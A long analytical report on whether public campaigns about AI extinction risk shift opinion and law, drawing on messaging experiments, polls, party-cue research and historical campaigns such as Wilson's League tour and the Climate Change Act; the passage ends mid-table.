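Experiments can show the effect of a campaign's message, which polls can't. The largest such study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. It consisted of three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, about either extinction, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A comparison group saw none.

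Reading the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about a quarter of the distance between adjacent answers. It did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, which rose slightly in the first experiment. In the second, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the third experiment did not repeat this result.

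Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about three or four false positives, so they applied a stricter standard. The effect of extinction headlines on the five-point scale met this standard both times. The 0.42-point drop narrowly missed it, which is another reason to doubt that result.

These results are fairly good evidence against the complaint about distraction, but they are only modestly encouraging for campaigners. Even after reading about extinction, people considered immediate harms more likely. The team also asked some participants about petitions and AI policies, but the article reports results only for beliefs about AI's risks, so campaigners can't learn from it whether more worried readers are also more supportive.

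A longer text had a larger effect in a study designed to test something else. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI as if it were human changes what people think of it. Between January and May 2026, the researchers randomly gave 815 Americans different packets of articles and found that such language made little or no difference. To check that reading could change views at all, they gave 97 of these people a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks.

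After reading the packet, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if the packet had changed people's views than if it hadn't. The data on safety testing were 37 times more probable.

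The result was inconclusive, however, on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is the main point of most such warnings. The sample of 97 readers may have been too small. The result on safety testing is also less solid than its Bayes factor suggests, because people answered different questions on that subject before and after reading. If the later questions tended to produce more pessimistic answers, some of the change didn't come from the packet. The question about society doesn't have this problem.

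### A book talk at Harvard

The closest thing to a test of a persuasion tour is a survey at one of its stops. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for another 35, and took questions. Before and after the event, the two men asked the audience to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people in the room (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

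The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people could choose only from seven ranges, so the median could not move by less than a whole range. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Heard about the subject before | People | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
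| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

One person had heard nothing before. Only an hour or so passed between the surveys, so outside news can't explain the rise. But the organisers wrote the study. People who have just listened politely to a speaker may also lean towards his view, and those who disliked the talk may have left without answering. The newcomers' 12 points are based on answers from 15 people.

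The audience is a bigger problem for anyone planning a tour, because most of the people who came had views with little room to change, much as in Cincinnati in 1947. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The newcomers were the easiest to persuade, but they made up less than a fifth of the respondents.

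Soares faced objections from a moderator who had invited him. Opponents would push harder, and another study suggests that this matters. AI Impacts, a research group, showed arguments about AI risk to about 570 people. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, reports an average increase in perceived risk of 1.3% when people read only the arguments. When they also read counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. The effect also varied with whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. If the summary is accurate, campaigners will probably lose much of what they gain with friendly audiences once voters hear the other side.

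None of these studies followed people long enough to see whether the effect faded, as persuasion effects usually do. Hou's participants answered in a single session, and Kestin and Soares surveyed theirs on the same evening.

### Worry is one thing and policy another

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious found that conservatives and liberals in its focus groups backed six AI policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they were worried about catastrophic risks. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these groups, in which men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy.

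The groups reacted very differently to two arguments for taking catastrophe seriously. In July, the script cited warnings from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on participants, many of whom were horrified.

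That is useful advice for a speaker, but it isn't a measured effect. Engagious gives no scores, didn't randomly assign people to scripts, and changed other things between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped.

Messages about extinction did worst at making people willing to act in two message tests, but the most effective message differed. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children worked best. Social Change Lab, a British group that researches social movements, planned similar experiments with eight versions of a message. In its British trial, which randomly assigned 3,467 adults, environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and human extinction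 14. The two tests used different countries, wording and measures, which may explain why different messages came top. The poor result for extinction is harder to dismiss because it appeared in both, although an index that ranks messages against each other doesn't show how many people any of them would get to act.

So far, headlines about extinction have made people more likely to believe AI could cause it, but people often support rules without that belief, and messages about extinction are not very effective at getting strangers to act. A campaign for ordinary safety rules could therefore leave extinction out and lose little, while a campaign to ban superintelligence has to mention it, because the ban makes no sense without that danger.

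The nearest evidence on marches comes from environmental protests. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a randomised trial in Britain that used 100 real news articles about disruptive protests. The 2,573 people who had just read one were more likely to treat the environment as an important issue than the 649 who hadn't. This is encouraging because AI campaigns lack salience more than anything else. But the trial required those readers to read an article, whereas most people never see any coverage of a march of 300.

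### Why 2026 is so hard to read

To find out whether an event changed public opinion, researchers can use an interrupted time series. They take many readings of the same question from before the event, work out the trend, extend it past the event and compare it with what actually happened. In its simplest form:

expected opinion at time t = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

Here a is the starting level and b is the trend before the event. T is the time of the first reading after the event, and D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The two numbers of interest are c, the jump, and d, the change in the trend afterwards.

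Suppose a monthly poll puts concern at 50% in January, and concern rises by half a point a month. On that trend, concern would reach 53.5% in August. If something happens in late July and the August poll finds 57%, the jump is 3.5 points above the trend. If the November poll finds 55%, exactly what the old trend would have given, the jump has faded completely.

The method needs frequent readings, and the best AI polls don't provide them. Pew asks its question once a year and finished its 2026 survey on 28 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Quinnipiac and Napolitan News asked theirs in March. So these polls can't show any effect of the attack or of the autumn's campaigns. They also limit how much credit campaigners can claim for the increase in worry since 2025, because most of it had happened by March 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's advertisements had been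 running for about a month.

Even with weekly polls, a before-and-after comparison could not separate an event's effect from the effects of everything else that happened at the same time. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. On Saturday 12 September, CBS News reported, Amodei called for leading AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed. President Trump posted about AI seven times on Monday 14 September, and the Pro-Human Assembly met in Washington the next day. If concern rose between 1 and 16 September, the rise would have at least four possible causes, only one of them a campaign. The rest of the summer was no less eventful, since OpenAI paused some of its training in August.

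The causes also aren't independent. Most of the people in Engagious' focus groups had not heard about Hugging Face until the moderator, following a script, told them about a month after the break-in became public. If a volunteer tells the same story at a library talk and a listener becomes worried, that worry depends on both the break-in and the campaign that told the listener about it. Neither would have been enough alone, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the effect belongs to each.

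Comparing states offers the best chance of separating the effect of the advertisements from that of the break-in, because news of the break-in was national while the first advertisements ran in only five states. A pollster who had asked the same questions in those states and in similar ones, before and after February 2026, could have made a difference-in-differences comparison. The evidence would have been stronger still if the Institute had randomly chosen which local television markets got the advertisements first.

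It would also help to know what people worry about. The Institute's advertisements were about children and work, whereas the break-in was about machines escaping control. If the advertisements worked, worry about children should have risen most where they ran. If the break-in changed minds, worry about losing control should have risen everywhere at once, and most among people who had heard of it. Researchers would need a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, because people who already fear AI are the most likely to notice news about it.

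### Will Republicans follow Trump?

AI did not divide American voters by party the way climate change does, at least until autumn 2026. From 2021, a larger share of Republicans than Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025, the gap had closed, with Republicans at 50% and Democrats at 51%, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a repost of Pew's analysis. Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, also found similar support in both parties for more regulation, which they said was true of few other issues.

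On some questions, Democrats are more worried than Republicans or more in favour of rules. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted safety rules even if that meant slower development. When YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were. In August 2023, Republicans had been three points more likely than Democrats to think AI could someday threaten humanity. These figures come from different questions, so they can't show whether division is growing. On the one question that Pew has repeated, the parties moved closer together.

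Voters also hadn't decided which party they trusted more on AI. In a 2026 survey (Miami Herald, 2026), 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, saw "real potential rewards" for whichever party could convince the public it had the right approach.

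In posts on 14 September, Trump called fears about rapid AI development a "HOAX" and said all AI needed was a strong president. Chip Roy told the Assembly the next day that he disagreed, and that some of his free-enterprise Republican friends had scolded him for raising the subject. Vice President JD Vance was less dismissive than Trump, saying there were "obviously risks". Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has introduced a bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte on independent evaluation of AI models, admitted that the president's opposition made things harder for her Republican colleagues.

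Research on party cues gives some reason to expect Republican voters to move towards Trump's position on AI. In an experiment published in 2019, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told was his, especially if they knew little about politics. Such a cue should shift opinion on AI easily, since few voters have held a view on it for long.

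But voters have to hear a cue before they can follow it. John Zaller's 1992 theory of public opinion predicts that when party leaders disagree, the people who follow politics most closely divide first. The voters who would follow Trump most readily are often the least likely to have read his posts. Republicans who do pay attention will also have heard Roy and Steve Bannon, so they can oppose Trump on AI without feeling that they have changed sides. This suggests that a gap will open slowly, starting with the most attentive voters, but will open faster if Trump regularly talks about AI at his rallies.

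Pew, Gallup and Navigator Research all conducted their polls before the posts, so the results can't show whether this has begun. A pollster could find out fairly cheaply by randomly dividing a few thousand Republicans into three equal groups, telling one what Trump said, another what Roy said and the third nothing, then asking everyone the same question about AI rules.

The same survey should include Democrats, because a cue from Trump can push them the other way. If he calls the danger a hoax and Democrats become more worried as a result, the gap between the parties will widen even if no Republican changes their mind. Total support for rules would then rise, but a bill that needs Republican votes could become harder to pass because it would look like a Democratic cause.

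## What did comparable tours and campaigns for other causes achieve?

Three of the five campaigns described here ended with a government doing much of what the campaigners wanted, though in each case people in government also had their own reasons to act. Woodrow Wilson's tour for the League of Nations failed even though he was president. A tour about fossil-fuel investments seems to have changed the climate debate more than it changed any law.

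### Wilson and the League of Nations, 1919

The Treaty of Versailles made peace with Germany after the First World War and created the League of Nations, an organisation meant to prevent future wars. The United States could join only if two thirds of the Senate approved the treaty. President Wilson wanted the Senate to approve it unchanged. Many senators objected to Article Ten, in which members promised to protect one another from attack, because they thought it weakened Congress's power to decide when the country went to war.

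Wilson began by briefing senators one at a time at the White House. Between 18 July and 1 August 1919, he met 22 Republicans and four Democrats, more than a quarter of the Senate, according to Wolfensberger (2011), in *Woodrow Wilson, the Senate and the League of Nations Fight*. Neither these meetings nor a later session answering the Foreign Relations Committee's questions changed minds. An earlier briefing, in February, had gone so badly that one Republican compared it to having tea with the Mad Hatter, according to CFR's *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles*.

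Wilson then appealed to the senators' voters on a train tour that opened in Columbus, Ohio, on 4 September. Morse (1989), in *The Legal and Political Foundations and Meaning of President Wilson's Great Western Tour*, counts 42 speeches in 22 days across 16 states. According to Morse, Wilson hoped the public would influence senators including Porter McCumber of North Dakota, Frank Kellogg of Minnesota and William Borah of Idaho. Wilson collapsed after speaking in Pueblo, Colorado, on 25 September and cancelled the remaining stops. A stroke soon afterwards paralysed his left side.

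The votes show no evidence that the tour won over any senators. On 19 November, 38 senators voted for the treaty as Wilson had presented it, and 53 voted against. McCumber was the only Republican among the 38, and he had supported the League since the spring.

Some senators later changed position, but away from what Wilson wanted. In March 1920 the Senate voted on a version of the treaty with reservations drafted by Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader. Wilson told Democrats to reject it, but 21 of them voted for it, according to Bailey in *Woodrow Wilson Wouldn't Yield*. (Wolfensberger says 23, which is Bailey's figure for the Democrats who obeyed.) The vote was 49 to 35 in favor, seven short of the required two thirds.

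Iowa is a good place to look for an effect of Wilson's tour, because he did well there and both of its senators were Republicans who might have been persuadable. Margulies (1990), in *Senate Moderates in the League of Nations Battle*, describes enthusiastic crowds in Des Moines and a statewide newspaper that supported the League. Two hostile senators who followed Wilson's route attracted much less interest. Iowa's Senator William Kenyon admitted that most Iowans favoured the League's charter as it stood, but he kept criticising it. Iowa's other senator, Albert Cummins, had attacked Article Ten in February. As the tour was ending, he was still telling the Senate that the League would shackle the United States, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Mr. Wilson's Campaign* (1919).

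Kenyon and Cummins were among eight Republicans whom Margulies calls moderates. Wilson needed their votes, but even if all eight had joined the ten Republicans who wanted only mild reservations and every Democrat except two firm opponents, the treaty would have had 63 votes (8 + 10 + 45), one short of two thirds of the full Senate.

Wilson had reason to expect this resistance, because he had warned in lectures in 1907 that the Senate tends to become more stubborn when a president rouses the public against it. Voters had since gained the right to elect senators directly, but only about a third of the seats were up for election in 1920. Bailey points out that even if supporters had replaced every opponent who was up for re-election, Wilson would still have lacked the two-thirds majority he needed for a treaty without reservations.

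Three of Wilson's opponents, Borah, Hiram Johnson and James Reed, also toured and drew large crowds. Wolfensberger quotes a historian who judged the contest for public opinion a draw. Johnson kept touring until 11 October, two weeks after Wilson had gone home, according to a Utah newspaper report, *Urges Rejection of Peace Pact*.

The best evidence that the tour helped is a late September report in the New Zealand Herald that observers thought it had stopped a Democratic defection. Their judgement wasn't very reliable, because they also thought the tour had insured the treaty against defeat. By November, the Democrats' leader in the Senate was telling Wilson that the treaty lacked even a simple majority, according to The History of the Twentieth Century's *1919 The United States IV* (2020).

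The tour may even have hurt the treaty. Bailey thinks Wilson's collapse made him more stubborn and that a few compromises would probably have secured the Senate's approval. President Profiles' *The treaty fight in the United States 1919 1920* also stresses his order to Democrats to reject any reservations. If a healthy Wilson would have compromised, the tour deprived the treaty of its most important negotiator, but he had already refused to compromise in August, when he was well. Schmuhl's *American political culture, Ireland and the League of Nations* blames pressure from Irish Americans as well as obstinacy.

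The Senate's two-thirds rule would also apply to a formal treaty on superintelligence, so 34 of today's 100 senators could block one. Bailey estimates that about four fifths of senators in 1919 claimed to support the League treaty in some form, but no version passed. A campaign that collects signatures for a general statement about AI could have the same problem once lawmakers have to agree on a text.

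### The atomic scientists, 1945–46

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, President Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill. It would have given a new commission broad powers over atomic energy and allowed military officers to run it. Scientists who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

Many scientists who had worked on the bomb objected. According to APS, the American physicists' society, they ran an unprecedented publicity campaign and lobbied extensively in Washington that autumn and winter. They argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage research, and that atomic weapons needed international control. Their new federation had a small office and one secretary, but the League of Women Voters, a large trade union federation and the Farm Bureau supported civilian control, according to the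 National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

The campaign got results quickly. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that a House committee "flooded with scientists' protests" had begun overhauling the bill. Truman withdrew his support for it, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that gave control to a civilian commission, according to a history from Y-12, a plant that had made material for the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, opposed the substitute, but Congress passed it the following July and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

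The TIME report is useful evidence because a news magazine linked the committee's change of course to the protests at the time. In *Our History*, FAS claims it was instrumental in passing the law, but this is weaker evidence because any campaign group would want to believe that about itself.

The change had other causes too. Truman's own staff disliked the May-Johnson bill because its part-time commissioners would have been largely independent of the president. McMahon, a first-term senator, had made atomic energy his subject and chaired the Senate committee on it. The scientists were also divided. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the original bill acceptable. So the protests probably gave Truman's advisers and McMahon a chance to replace a bill they already wanted to change. Without the protests,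 Congress might well have passed it before McMahon and the advisers could organise.

The scientists' campaign succeeded on who should run atomic energy but did less well on how freely scientists could talk about it. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while senators were working on the bill, and the final law severely restricted atomic information. It allowed the death penalty for passing on secrets with intent to harm the United States.

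The campaign failed to secure international control of atomic energy. Oppenheimer helped write an American plan for an international body to own or manage the dangerous parts of atomic energy, and the government presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Americans wanted inspections and controls in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviets also refused to give up their veto over punishments for violators. The talks produced no agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

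Persuading more Americans would not have solved this problem. The scientists had no way to lobby Stalin, and neither government wanted to act first while the other might cheat.

The atomic scientists' campaign is probably the closest historical match to campaigning on AI. In both cases, people who had worked on a technology warned the public about it, and lawmakers relied on experts to understand it. But after Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, whereas the danger from superintelligence is still a prediction. The other big difference is that the American government owned the bomb and the factories that made it. General Groves could lobby against McMahon's bill, but he had no shareholders to protect and could not pay for election advertising.

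### Bono's "Heart of America" tour, 2002

On 1 December 2002, World AIDS Day, the Irish singer Bono set out from Lincoln, Nebraska, on a week-long bus tour of the American Midwest. He and his companions, including a Ugandan nurse living with HIV, spoke at churches, universities and truck stops. They asked Americans to press their government for much more money to fight AIDS in Africa.

Eight weeks later, in his State of the Union address, President George W. Bush proposed spending $15 billion over five years on AIDS abroad, including $10 billion in new money. The House approved the programme by 375 votes to 41, and Bush signed it into law in May 2003. The American government now credits the programme, called PEPFAR, with saving about 25 million lives.

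White House staff had been working on the plan for months and had nearly finished it when Bono's bus left Lincoln, so those dates alone don't show that the tour produced it. In June 2002, Bush announced $500 million to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, and asked his deputy chief of staff, Josh Bolten, to propose something bigger. Bolten's small group, which included Anthony Fauci, the government's leading expert on infectious diseases, spent the summer and autumn working out in private how many people the United States could treat and what that would cost.

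The tour therefore can't have started the plan. It could at most have influenced Bush's final decision that winter or the later vote in Congress. Bush had other reasons to approve the money. The price of a year's treatment had fallen from about $12,000 to under $300, as he told Congress, so the same budget could treat forty times as many people. Several of his closest advisers also supported a large programme on religious or moral grounds.

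Bono's private lobbying is more likely to have mattered than his tour. He had been meeting senior Republicans for more than two years, and in May 2002 he travelled around Africa with Bush's treasury secretary. One of the politicians he met was Jesse Helms, a conservative senator who had long opposed foreign aid and spending on AIDS. In early 2002, Helms said publicly that he was ashamed of having done so little about AIDS and called for $500 million to protect babies from it. The evangelical preacher Franklin Graham had also lobbied Helms, so Bono was not the only influence on him. Helms's change of mind came before Bush's first announcement and made it much safer for other Republicans to support the cause.

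AI campaigners can copy parts of this approach. The Future of Life Institute has worked with Christian leaders and advertised in states far from the technology industry. But Bono was asking for money to buy drugs that already worked, and Bush could provide it without closing anyone's business or waiting for another country to do the same.

The case also shows how the timing of events can mislead. If the Bolten group's work had stayed secret, a historian would have found a tour in December, an announcement in January and no other obvious cause. Governments often keep plans private until they announce them, so a campaign can easily get credit for a decision that officials had nearly made before it began.

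### The Big Ask, 2005–08

Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask with Radiohead's singer, Thom Yorke, in May 2005 to campaign for a law committing the British government to cutting carbon emissions every year. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined a wider climate coalition, according to lgonza and a co-author. That was about 310 letters for each of the 646 MPs, compared with about nine that the People's Vote emails produced in 2019. A motion supporting the proposed law was signed by 412 MPs, or 64%.

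The government announced a climate bill in November 2006, 18 months after the launch. The Commons gave the bill its final approval in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3, and it became the Climate Change Act a month later. No other country had a national law with binding long-term emissions targets at the time.

Two other events help explain the government's decision. David Cameron became leader of the Conservatives in December 2005 and used the environment to change his party's image. By September 2006 he was publicly calling for a climate bill, and Labour ministers did not want to look less green than their opponents. On 30 October 2006, the economist Nicholas Stern concluded in a review for the Treasury that uncontrolled climate change would cost far more than preventing it. The government announced its bill 16 days later.

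Stern's review probably helped by answering the objection that cutting emissions would ruin the economy. Although it came last, it is unlikely to have led to the bill on its own. Sixteen days is a very short time to choose a bill for the coming year, and ministers had been discussing one before the review came out. The review was also mainly about the economics of climate change worldwide and did not propose this particular law.

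Party competition is a stronger rival explanation. It accounts for the timing and the near-unanimous vote for a law that would bind governments for decades. It doesn't explain why the parties competed over legally binding targets rather than green taxes or wind farms. The campaign had given them a specific proposal that hundreds of MPs had already endorsed. Cameron could support it without inventing a policy, and Labour could match him by introducing a bill.

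Bryony Worthington, who worked on the Big Ask at Friends of the Earth, also moved to the government and helped draft the bill. But Friends of the Earth didn't get the yearly targets it had asked for. The Act set limits for five-year periods instead, which gave ministers more room to make up for a year of high emissions.

This is the most convincing success of the five campaigns. Britain would probably have passed some climate legislation in those years without it, because both main parties wanted to be seen to act, but the law might well have been weaker or come later.

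Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill could one day play the same part as the Big Ask's proposal, since it is a finished text that a party leader could adopt. No British party leader has yet used AI safety to embarrass the others, as Cameron did with the climate. The Climate Change Act was also easier to vote for, because it put a legal duty on the government and left later ministers to decide which businesses would bear the cost. Sobel's bill would immediately make it a crime to build superintelligence, which several of the world's richest companies say they are trying to do.

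### "Do the Math" and fossil-fuel divestment, 2012

The climate writer Bill McKibben began his "Do the Math" tour of 21 American cities in November 2012, the day after the presidential election. He and Jon Warnow, who now runs Humans in Control, were both co-founders of 350.org. In the calculation that gave the tour its name, people could release about 565 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a reasonable chance of keeping global warming below 2°C. Fossil-fuel companies and countries already had reserves that would release 2,795 billion tonnes if burned, about five times as much.

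McKibben wanted universities, churches and pension funds to stop buying shares in fossil-fuel companies and to sell their existing shares within five years. Congress had dropped a major climate bill in 2010, so he chose a demand that students could take to their own university's trustees. Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania had already started a similar campaign, but the tour helped turn a few local efforts into a national one.

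By late 2021, nearly 1,500 institutions with about $39 trillion in assets had made some kind of fossil fuel divestment commitment. The $39 trillion is as misleading as Team Human's 300 million subscribers, because it includes everything the institutions own. A $100 billion fund with 4% of its money in fossil fuels adds $100 billion to the total even if it sells only its $500 million of coal shares. Another investor buys those shares, so the sale takes no money directly from the coal company.

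Harvard's president rejected fossil-fuel divestment in 2013, and the university announced only in 2021, after nine years of student campaigning, that it would let its remaining fossil-fuel investments expire. Fossil-fuel shares had also done badly for much of that time, so a university could have sold them for purely financial reasons.

Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied whether the divestment campaign changed the way people talked about climate policy. They analysed about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015 using network text analysis, in which software records which ideas appear together and how central each one is to the debate. Divestment gained only limited ground, but ideas that had been marginal in the American debate, such as a carbon tax, became more prominent and respectable.

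Schifeling and Hoffman explain this as a radical flank effect, in which a group with an extreme demand makes other demands look moderate. When students ask a university to treat oil companies like tobacco companies, a carbon tax sounds like a compromise. McKibben's argument that companies owned fuel they could never safely burn also spread to the financial press, where writers discussed such fuel as a risk to investors.

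The study can't show that McKibben caused the change. During the same years, the United States introduced new rules on power plants, renewable energy prices fell, and governments prepared for the Paris climate agreement. Carbon Tracker, a financial research group, had published the figures McKibben used in his calculation in 2011. In 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, warned insurers that fossil-fuel reserves might become worthless, and he had far more influence with investors than a student protest did. A comparison with countries that had no divestment campaign might have helped separate these causes.

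More respectable ideas don't always become laws either. Congress has still not passed a carbon tax.

Some AI campaigners hope for a radical flank effect. If PauseAI and ControlAI demand a ban, lawmakers may see compulsory safety testing as a reasonable compromise. The demand can also backfire if opponents persuade the public that everyone who wants testing secretly wants a ban. Of the five campaigns, McKibben's faced the opponent most like today's AI industry. The fossil-fuel companies had plenty of money, long experience of lobbying and a product that their critics used every day.

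### What the five cases have in common

| Campaign | Specific demand | Allies in office | Organised opposition | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 1919 | Approve the treaty unchanged | Most Democrats; almost no Republicans | Strong, with its own speaking tours | After negotiators had settled the text | Senate rejected the treaty |
| Atomic scientists, 1945–46: civilian control | Replace the May-Johnson bill | McMahon, some of Truman's staff | Groves and supporters of military control | While Congress was writing the law | Enacted |
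| Atomic scientists, 1945–46: international control | Put atomic weapons under a world body | Some American officials; none in Moscow | The Soviet government; American supporters of secrecy | As the Cold War began | Failed |
| Bono, 2002 | More money for AIDS in Africa | Senior Republicans and Democrats | Weak | When officials had nearly finished a plan | Enacted, mostly for other reasons |
| Big Ask, 2005–08 | A law with binding emissions cuts | MPs from all main parties | Weak | As two parties competed over the environment | Enacted, with five-year limits |
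| Do the Math, 2012 | Sell fossil-fuel shares | Few needed | Strong | After Congress had dropped a climate bill | Many partial commitments; no law |

Support from more than one party looks more important than a specific demand or a powerful ally. The three demands that became law had it, and Wilson's did not. All five campaigns had a specific demand, so having one evidently isn't enough. Wilson's was so specific that he rejected every alternative. A powerful ally isn't enough either, since Wilson was president and his own campaign failed.

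Timing seems to matter too. The atomic scientists and Friends of the Earth made their demands before ministers or legislators had settled on a text, while Wilson asked the Senate to accept a finished one. This fits Camp and colleagues' suggestion that lobbying has more influence early in a bill's life. It also fits the studies of presidential appeals, which found that presidents rarely changed opinion but could sometimes use the support they already had.

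These are ideas to test, and five cases can't confirm them. The table lists four features that might explain the outcomes. Even if each feature were only present or absent, they could combine in 16 ways, and the table has only six rows. The features also tend to occur together. A popular, cheap proposal will attract allies from several parties and provoke little opposition, so its popularity may explain both.

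### Why famous campaigns make success look common

Campaigns that won are better remembered than those that failed. Friends of the Earth still celebrates the Big Ask, and historians have reason to write about it because of the Climate Change Act. A campaign that collected 200 MPs' signatures and then closed may have left little record beyond an old web page.

Campaigns can seem more successful than they are if historians are more likely to write about successes than failures. Suppose 100 campaigns ask for a new law and 10 get one. Historians write about nine of the 10 successes but only nine of the 90 failures, perhaps the ones that involved a president or a pop star. Someone who reads about all 18 campaigns will find that half succeeded, although the true rate is one in ten.

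Studying only successful campaigns can also make common features look like causes of success. Suppose all ten winners had a specific demand, but so did 80 of the 90 losers. Someone who looked only at the winners might advise other campaigns to make specific demands too. That advice would be harmless but would barely help, because about 11% of the campaigns with a specific demand won (10 of 90), compared with 10% of all campaigns.

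Fame also affects how much credit a campaign gets. Bono's tour makes a better story than months of budget work by White House staff. Campaign groups need to encourage donors and volunteers, so they write histories in which their own work was decisive. Officials have the opposite incentive, since they would rather say they acted on the merits than because of pressure from voters' letters.

The five cases here have the same bias toward famous cases, even though they include failures. Wilson's tour is famous because he was president, and the scientists are famous because of the atomic bomb. The comparison of ControlAI with eight other British campaigns also has this bias.

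A fairer estimate would start with a list made before the outcomes were known. For example, a researcher could take every motion in the British Parliament over 20 years that asked for a new law and gained more than 200 signatures, then check how many of those laws passed within five years. Parliament publishes the motions and their signatories, so the list would include forgotten campaigns, though not those that never gained enough signatures. But ControlAI has passed 100 signatories, and a group at that stage most needs to know what usually happens next.

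### What is different about AI

None of the three successful demands threatened a rich industry's main business. AI companies and their investors have far more to lose from a ban on superintelligence than anyone lost from the Climate Change Act or PEPFAR. They also have the money to fight one, including the $125 million that one political committee opposed to AI regulation had raised. Campaigners in 1946 and 2006 did not have to worry that lawmakers who agreed with them would face millions of dollars of attack ads at the next election.

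The AI industry is less united than the oil industry was during McKibben's tour. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both called for a slower pace, and no oil company's chief executive did anything similar at the time. Companies may accept rules that apply equally to their competitors. This division is more likely to help campaigns for moderate rules than campaigns for a ban, because a common testing standard would let companies keep selling their products, while a ban would end their most ambitious plans.

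Getting rival states to agree is a harder problem. Congress and Parliament could each pass the laws described above on their own, and those laws did some good whatever other countries did. If only one country stopped developing superintelligence, it would have less protection, because a rival could still build it. Each government would want proof that the other had stopped before giving anything up itself, much as the Americans and Soviets did in 1946.

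Campaigners can lobby in Washington, London and Ottawa, but they can't run a similar public campaign in Beijing. Their best hope is that the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. The United States and China have at least agreed to talk about AI incidents, while the atomic scientists couldn't count on a comparable agreement from the Soviet Union.

In 1963, despite the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Years of protest about radioactive fallout helped, as did the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both sides the previous autumn. Each side could also detect most forbidden tests from outside the other's borders, so they didn't have to settle their long argument about inspections. The treaty still allowed them to test underground and to keep building bombs. A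 ban on superintelligence would require them to give up much more, and it would be harder to check from a distance.

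## How can anyone tell whether a campaign changed a law?

Usually nobody can be certain that a campaign changed a law, though some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others. A campaign's effect on opinion or signatures is easier to measure because there are many people to compare. But a parliament passes one climate act, and nobody can observe what it would have done without Friends of the Earth.

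By the time a law passes, dozens of groups and officials have usually worked on it, often for years, and each can honestly remember doing something important. A group's record also depends on which bills it chooses to work on. It can have a fine record without adding anything if it backs only bills that are likely to pass, while a group that takes on nearly hopeless causes can look useless even if it has achieved more than anyone else could have.

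### How often does policy change at all?

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 American federal issues for about four years each, starting between 1999 and 2002. They chose the issues by drawing organisations at random from lobbying records, favouring the most active, and asking a lobbyist at each what he or she had worked on most recently. This avoids the bias towards famous campaigns, so the sample includes obscure issues, such as what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes, as well as prominent ones, such as trade with China.

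| What happened to the policy | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
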